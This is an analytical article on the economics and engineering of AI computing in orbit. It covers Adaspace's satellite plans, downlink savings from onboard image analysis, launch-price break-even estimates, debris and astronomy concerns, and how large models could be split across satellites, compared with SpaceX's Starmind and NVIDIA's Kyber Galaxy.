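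Adaspace plans to spend 24.4% of the net proceeds of its listing (about HK$159 million) on a satellite design and testing center in Shenzhen and 35.6% (about HK$232 million) on research and development. The center will cost RMB 543 million, so the listing will pay for only part of it. The rest of the proceeds will go to purposes such as acquisitions and working capital, as 东方财富网's *国星宇航(06935.HK)拟全球发售3012.10万股 11月5日起招股* (2026) reports.

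The net proceeds would pay for only about 20 satellites at the average order price, even if Adaspace spent all the money on them. The company's research plans from May 2026 include nine test satellites. The two most powerful are planned to have 128 POPS each, four times Libra's rating but only about a twentieth of what the 2,800-satellite plan requires of a single training satellite.

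## What computing in orbit is useful for and what it costs

To pay for 2,800 satellites, Adaspace needs customers who have a use for computing in orbit that the ground can't serve more cheaply. Owners of observation satellites could use it to analyze their data before sending results over a downlink with limited bandwidth. People and machines on the ground could also send questions to a model in orbit, as Adaspace's operators did with Qwen-3. The case for computing in orbit is much stronger for analyzing satellite data than for answering questions from the ground.

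### Analyzing images before sending them down

Suppose a satellite takes images of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels, in four color bands with 12 bits each. One raw image contains

10,000 × 10,000 × 4 × 12 = 4.8 billion bits, or 600 megabytes.

If the onboard computer finds a forest fire in an image, the useful result may be a line of text of about 200 bytes with the fire's position, size and time. The table assumes a downlink of 100 megabits per second and a pass of eight minutes.

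| What the satellite sends | Size | Transmission time | Number per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 600 MB | 48 seconds | 10 |
| Image compressed to a tenth | 60 MB | 4.8 seconds | 100 |
| Text with a cutout of 500 by 500 pixels | 1.5 MB | 0.12 seconds | 4,000 |
| Text alone | 200 bytes | 16 microseconds | 30 million |

At one meter per pixel, each image covers ten by ten kilometers, and the satellite could take a thousand of them in about 24 minutes of flight. With five passes a day, it could send down only 50 raw images. Sending text instead saves 48 seconds of transmission per image, or more than 13 hours for the day's thousand images, which would take 100 passes to send in raw form.

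The text still has to wait for the next pass over a ground station unless another satellite relays it. Even a slow relay link can carry a 200-byte message, while a raw image would occupy the link for hours.

The main risk is that the software overlooks a fire and nobody ever sees the image. The cloud detector that Du and colleagues tested was right on only about 40% of image tiles from an unfamiliar camera until they retrained it. A cautious operator would therefore send a cutout of the image along with the text and keep the raw images on board for a while. If the first group's 30 terabytes of storage are divided evenly among its satellites, each has room for about 4,000 raw images, or four days' worth.

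None of this requires a general-purpose language model, although one could help by turning an operator's written request into instructions for the image software.

NVIDIA sells small Jetson modules for this purpose and makes the same argument for them, that sending only results cuts downlink costs and delays. Supporters and critics of orbital computing agree more on this use than on any other. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a critical analysis from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, considers it a credible early market. He says the same of computers on communications satellites, which can share the antennas, laser links and operators the network needs anyway.

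### Answering users on the ground

Turyshev is much more skeptical about general computing for users on Earth, because it competes directly with ground data centers. By one of his tests, a task suits orbit if its communication intensity is low, meaning that few bits cross between space and ground for each joule the computer uses.

Text does well on this test because it requires few bits per joule of computing. A 500-byte question and a 1,200-byte answer contain 13,600 bits. At the 1.84 joules per token measured on a Jetson module, a 300-token answer takes about 550 joules, which gives 25 bits per joule. At that ratio, a satellite with a 120-kilowatt computer would need a connection of 3 megabits per second. Data-center chips that answer many users at once use much less energy per token, so the required data rate could be a hundred times higher, but a laser link could still carry it. Sending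 up a 600-megabyte image for the same amount of computing would require almost 9 million bits per joule.

Delay is not a serious obstacle for a chatbot either. Troch and colleagues calculated the round-trip signal time to computers in a dawn-dusk orbit at 650 kilometers.

| Route | User directly below the orbit | User 10,000 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Through other low-orbiting satellites | 5.4 ms | about 80 ms |
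| Through fiber and a ground station | 6.4 ms | about 150 ms |
| Through a geostationary satellite | about 520 ms | about 520 ms |

The longer distance applies to people near local noon or midnight. Even a half-second delay is tolerable in a chat, but an AI agent that uses tools on the ground may have to wait for each result before taking its next step, so 100 steps through a geostationary satellite would add 52 seconds. A coding agent might also send large parts of a program back and forth.

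A computer in orbit can serve users on the ground, but that alone gives them no reason to prefer it to a data center, which would provide the same text, usually from a larger model. *Seizing strategic high ground of space computing power*, the analysis in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, similarly argues that orbital computing is valuable in places without network coverage, for data that exceed the capacity of the links, and for urgent tasks. It recommends that computers in orbit and on the ground work together, and lists launch costs, chip performance and the lack of a proven business model among China's obstacles.

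By this standard, the Qwen-3 run demonstrated one of the weaker uses. Robots outside network coverage fit the Bulletin's argument better.

### Sunlight and the shortage of power

The argument for putting whole data centers in orbit is that solar panels can collect more energy there. A panel in the right orbit receives up to eight times as much energy a year as one at middle latitudes on the ground, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher. The orbiting panel also needs no land and little battery storage.

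A data center on the ground can wait years for a grid connection. According to projections Turyshev uses, American data centers will consume 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, up from 176 in 2023. Average demand would rise by 17 to 46 gigawatts, or 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts a year. He thinks transmission lines, equipment and connections limit growth in many places more than the amount of energy available does. SpaceX makes the same point in promoting Starmind, its planned network of computing satellites, and calls orbit the fastest way to expand.

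That depends on how fast SpaceX can launch. It plans to use Starship, its large rocket designed for full reuse. Canales (2026), in *Starmind: licensed, not proven*, counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, and notes that the rocket has reached orbit only twice. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned regulators over the plan, but the launch count is easy to put to use. If each rocket carries 100 tons and SpaceX achieves its advertised 70 kilowatts per ton, 145 launches would add

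145 × 100 × 70 = 1,015,000 kilowatts, or about one gigawatt a year.

This is less than a third of the lower estimate for growth in American demand. Adding 100 gigawatts a year would take about 14,000 launches.

### The launch price at which the costs meet

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the best-known estimate in favor of orbit. They take the mass of existing satellites per kilowatt of solar power, multiply it by the launch price per kilogram, and spread the result over the satellite's life. For a satellite like SpaceX's second-generation Starlink, a price of $200 per kilogram gives a launch cost of about $810 per kilowatt per year. American data centers pay $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year for power, depending on the region and the building's efficiency.

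Since the launch cost rises in proportion to the price per kilogram, the break-even price follows directly:

200 × 570 ÷ 810 = $141 per kilogram, and 200 × 3,000 ÷ 810 = $741 per kilogram.

The heaviest satellites in the comparison cost $7,500 per kilowatt per year to launch at the same price, and break-even for them falls to between $15 and $80.

They expect launch prices to fall to $200 per kilogram around 2035, because SpaceX's prices have dropped by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. At that rate, the price halves after roughly three doublings, when the total mass is eight times as large. Reaching $200 by then would require about 180 Starship launches a year, somewhat more than Canales counts as approved or cleared. With 70% fewer launches, they expect a price of about $300. If SpaceX reuses each Starship component ten times, the company's own cost could fall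 to $60 per kilogram, and customers might pay less than $250 even at a high profit margin.

However, this estimate compares only the launch cost and the power bill. It leaves out the cost of building the satellites, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues state that it is not a full economic analysis.

Turyshev includes the satellite. He compares everything that supplies a computer with power and cooling in orbit with the equivalent infrastructure on the ground, which he puts at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. For orbit to compete,

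(launch price + building cost per kilogram) × kilograms per kilowatt + communications + operations ≤ cost on the ground.

In his main example, a one-megawatt system needs 5,640 square meters of solar panels and 2,500 square meters of radiator. Including everything else, he estimates the system's mass at 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launch and construction together may cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, before he adds communications, operations and idle time. The public price of a dedicated launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9 alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit, which implies about $3,400 per kilogram.

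A launch price of $200 per kilogram would thus leave $50 to $800 per kilogram for building the satellite. Adaspace's orders average RMB 30.5 million per satellite, and its factories handle satellites of up to 500 kilograms, so its customers pay at least RMB 61,000, or more than $8,000, per kilogram. That price includes the computer and a profit, and mass production would lower it, but it would have to fall by at least nine tenths to reach even the top of that range.

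Much of the disagreement is over mass. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) relies on a claim by Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, that a gigawatt of computing weighs 10,000 tons. At $200 per kilogram, launching it would cost $2 billion, a small sum compared with the cost of a ground data center. The table applies Turyshev's ground costs to several masses. Of the four in the table, only Chenguang-1, the Chinese test satellite that weighs about 400 kilograms and has a peak power of about 6 kilowatts, has flown.

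| Basis | Mass per kilowatt | Launch cost per kilowatt at $200/kg | At $3,400/kg | Break-even for launch and construction together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's claim | 10 kg | $2,000 | $34,000 | $1,000–4,000/kg |
| SpaceX's advertised design | 14 kg | $2,900 | $49,000 | $700–2,800/kg |
| Turyshev's example | 40 kg | $8,000 | $136,000 | $250–1,000/kg |
| Chenguang-1 | 67 kg | $13,000 | $227,000 | $150–600/kg |

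SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton for an entire satellite implies less than half the 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt that Turyshev allows for panels, batteries and radiators alone. SpaceX has long experience in building light satellites in large numbers, and a large satellite can be lighter per kilowatt than a small test model like Chenguang-1. But the company does not say whether its figure refers to solar power, peak computing power or average computing power. Weighing a finished satellite and measuring the power its computer can use continuously would do more to settle the dispute than another cost model.

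### Short lives and no repairs

Radiation may be less of a problem than commonly thought. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues fired protons at one of Google's AI chips and its host computer. The chip's memory, its most sensitive part, showed irregularities after 2,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Behind good shielding, a satellite would collect only about 750 rads in five years. At one answer per second, silent calculation errors would affect about one in three million answers. The researchers consider this error rate acceptable for inference but want more research on training.

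Ordinary failures are more expensive in orbit, where no technician can replace a broken pump or cable to save the chips that depend on it. Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000 and draws 700 watts. On the ground, at the power prices in Google's paper, its electricity costs $400 to $2,100 a year. The chip costs $6,000 a year if it works for five years and $10,000 a year if it fails after three. That $4,000 difference is more than free sunlight could save, even at the highest of those power prices.

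A network of many satellites can keep working when individual satellites fail. In Turyshev's example of a one-gigawatt network made of 100-kilowatt satellites, each failure removes 0.01% of the capacity, though the owner still has to launch a replacement.

A satellite becomes outdated even if it never fails. When better chips arrive, the owner of a data center on the ground can install them in the same building with the same power connection, but a satellite's panels and radiators burn up along with its old chips. If the ground infrastructure lasts 15 years and a satellite lasts five, the satellite's owner has to buy three to cover the same period. Ignoring interest, this cuts Turyshev's break-even price to between $83 and $333 per kilogram.

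### Debris and the night sky

According to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026), the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorized up to one million Starmind satellites, each 70 to 75 meters long, at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers in November 2026. Canales reports that the FCC required no environmental review.

A million satellites would be dozens of times the number operating today. Large panels and radiators make each one a bigger target for debris. Objects in crossing orbits can collide at more than ten kilometers per second, and the fragments can hit other satellites. Air resistance usually removes debris at an altitude of 500 kilometers within years, but debris at 1,000 kilometers can stay in orbit for centuries. A satellite that fails there before lowering its orbit therefore remains a hazard for far longer than its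 working life.

Boucher (2026) reports in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* that SpaceX's first Starmind satellites would fly just below several Canadian satellites. The Canadian satellites will have to cross the Starmind layer when they come down at the end of their lives. If a million satellites last five years each, about 550 will re-enter the atmosphere every day.

Astronomers object because satellites reflect sunlight and leave bright streaks on long-exposure images. From directly below, a 70-meter satellite at 500 kilometers would look almost as wide as Jupiter does at its smallest. In a dawn-dusk orbit, it is in sunlight nearly all the time and passes overhead around twilight, when astronomers search for asteroids close to the sun. A darker surface reflects less light but absorbs more heat, which the radiators have to shed. Turning the panels edge-on to the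 ground reduces the light reflected toward it without adding heat.

Adaspace's plan is far smaller, but its 400 training satellites might each need about 1,900 square meters of panels, so they could be just as conspicuous. These harms mostly affect people who do not own the satellites, and a comparison of dollars per kilowatt can easily leave them out.

### Dividing a model among satellites

A large model may need more memory than one satellite has, and even when it fits, several computers can often serve many users more efficiently than one. In November 2026, Troch and colleagues studied which ways of dividing the work among satellites the laser links could support. They assumed each satellite carries a full rack of data-center chips and did not examine whether anyone could power or cool the rack.

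If one satellite processes the prompt and another generates the answer, the first must send its key-value cache to the second. For Qwen3-235B, the cache is 3.15 gigabytes for a text of about 8,000 tokens and 12.6 gigabytes for 32,000. At 100 gigabits per second, the transfer takes between a quarter of a second and one second, or 24 to 31% of the user's wait for the first word. At 800 gigabits per second, that share falls to 4 to 6%, about as low as in a data center. Moving the satellites from 300 meters to 1,000 kilometers apart adds only 3.3 milliseconds.

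Dividing each layer between satellites is much harder because every layer requires a round trip between them. One satellite handles attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, and another holds the experts. Troch and colleagues allot a tenth of the time per token to the exchanges between the two. At 100 tokens per second, that is one millisecond, during which data must make 188 one-way trips for Qwen3-235B. Each trip can take at most 5.3 microseconds, so the satellites can be no more than 1.6 kilometers apart, the distance light travels in that time. At 1,000 tokens per second, the limit shrinks to 160 meters. More bandwidth cannot extend it because it is set by the speed of light.

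Chen and colleagues propose a more flexible version in *SpaceMoE*, which spreads the experts over many satellites but keeps copies of the most used ones on the satellite that received the question. A model uses some experts far more often than others, so the satellite has to contact its neighbors only for the less-used ones, though each such request still delays the token.

A simpler method gives each satellite a block of consecutive layers. Chen and colleagues criticize it because the satellites have to work one after another, so the delay grows with each one added. But with two satellites, each token needs only one round trip. Over a distance of 1,000 kilometers, that trip takes 6.7 milliseconds, which would allow up to 150 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read.

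| Division of the work | Exchanges | Workable distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing on separate satellites | Once per question, several gigabytes | About 1,000 km with fast links |
| Two blocks of layers | One round trip per token, little data | About 1,000 km for a single chat |
| Attention and experts on separate satellites | One round trip per layer and token, little data | About 1 km |

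Google's design reduces the distance between satellites by flying 81 of them in a cluster of one kilometer radius, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. Their orbits need only small corrections to keep the formation together. The short distances also increase the laser power each satellite receives, because a beam spreads as it travels and the received power falls with the square of the distance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want links of about 10 terabits per second, while commercial laser terminals reach 1 to 100 gigabits per second. Their demonstrator reached 800 gigabits per second, but only over a short path on a laboratory bench.

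In theory, two satellites in Adaspace's first group could use their laser link to split a model between them. Each could run some of the layers, or one could process the prompt and the other generate the response. They are much too far apart for one to run the attention layers of a mixture-of-experts model while the other runs the experts. A model the size of Qwen3-8B fits on one satellite, so splitting it would mostly add delay.

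### Adaspace beside SpaceX and NVIDIA

SpaceX's first Starmind satellite, AI1, is to be 20 meters high and 70 meters across with its panels unfolded. Its computer is to use 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. Its link to the Starlink network makes AI1 similar to the communications satellites that Turyshev considers a promising place for computers, but SpaceX would still have to launch a separate satellite for the computing.

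Existing satellite designs may need less change than it seems to run AI in orbit. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* puts the third-generation Starlink satellite's solar power at 100 kilowatts, close to the 120 kilowatts that one rack of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips uses. Notebookcheck reports that SpaceX plans to fly prototypes of AI1 in early 2027 and begin volume production later that year. The first deadline in its FCC license is 2033. Canales expects limits on launches, cooling and chip life to keep Starmind to a pilot fleet at most.

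NVIDIA announced Kyber Galaxy, the computer for such satellites, on 1 December 2026. It is a version of the company's Vera Rubin data-center rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破* (杨, 2026) describes a design without cables that is about a third the size of the ground version. The computer tolerates radiation and can recover from flipped bits, and its materials release little gas in a vacuum. NVIDIA supplies only the computer, so its partners must provide the satellite, panels, cooling, communications and launch.

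In NVIDIA's announcement, Musk predicted that "the most economically compelling place to put compute will be space". 杨 cautions that Kyber Galaxy is a reference design for other companies to build on, and does not mean that large data centers are operating in orbit. Udinmwen's *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (2026) reports that the first launch is planned for 2027. NVIDIA had already announced a smaller product, the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, in March 2026, and Starcloud was among the companies working with it, according to Satellite Today's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026).

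| System | Computer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaspace's first group | Up to 744 TOPS per satellite | In orbit since May 2025, has run Qwen-3 |
| Starcloud-1 | One NVIDIA H100 | Launched in November 2025, has run Gemma and trained nanoGPT |
| Google's Suncatcher prototype | Four TPUs | Launched in October 2026, has returned an AI response |
| Adaspace's Libra | Rated at 32 PFLOPS, cooling for 10 kilowatts | Launched in October 2026, has trained a model for 45 minutes |
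| SpaceX's AI1 | 120 kilowatts on average | Announced, prototypes planned for 2027 |
| NVIDIA's Kyber Galaxy | 72 graphics processors | Announced, launch planned for 2027 |
| Google's cluster | TPUs on 81 satellites | Design study |

Adaspace's systems are among the most capable that have flown, and Libra has the longest published training run. SpaceX's AI1 would supply its computers with twelve times as much power as Libra's cooling can handle, but it is still only an announced design. Unlike Adaspace, SpaceX has its own rockets, a working laser network with customers on the ground, and access to NVIDIA's newest chips. If launch prices fall to a few hundred dollars per kilogram, SpaceX will benefit first. Adaspace can earn money sooner by analyzing satellite data, where even an expensive computer in orbit may be worth its price because it greatly reduces the amount of data sent to the ground.
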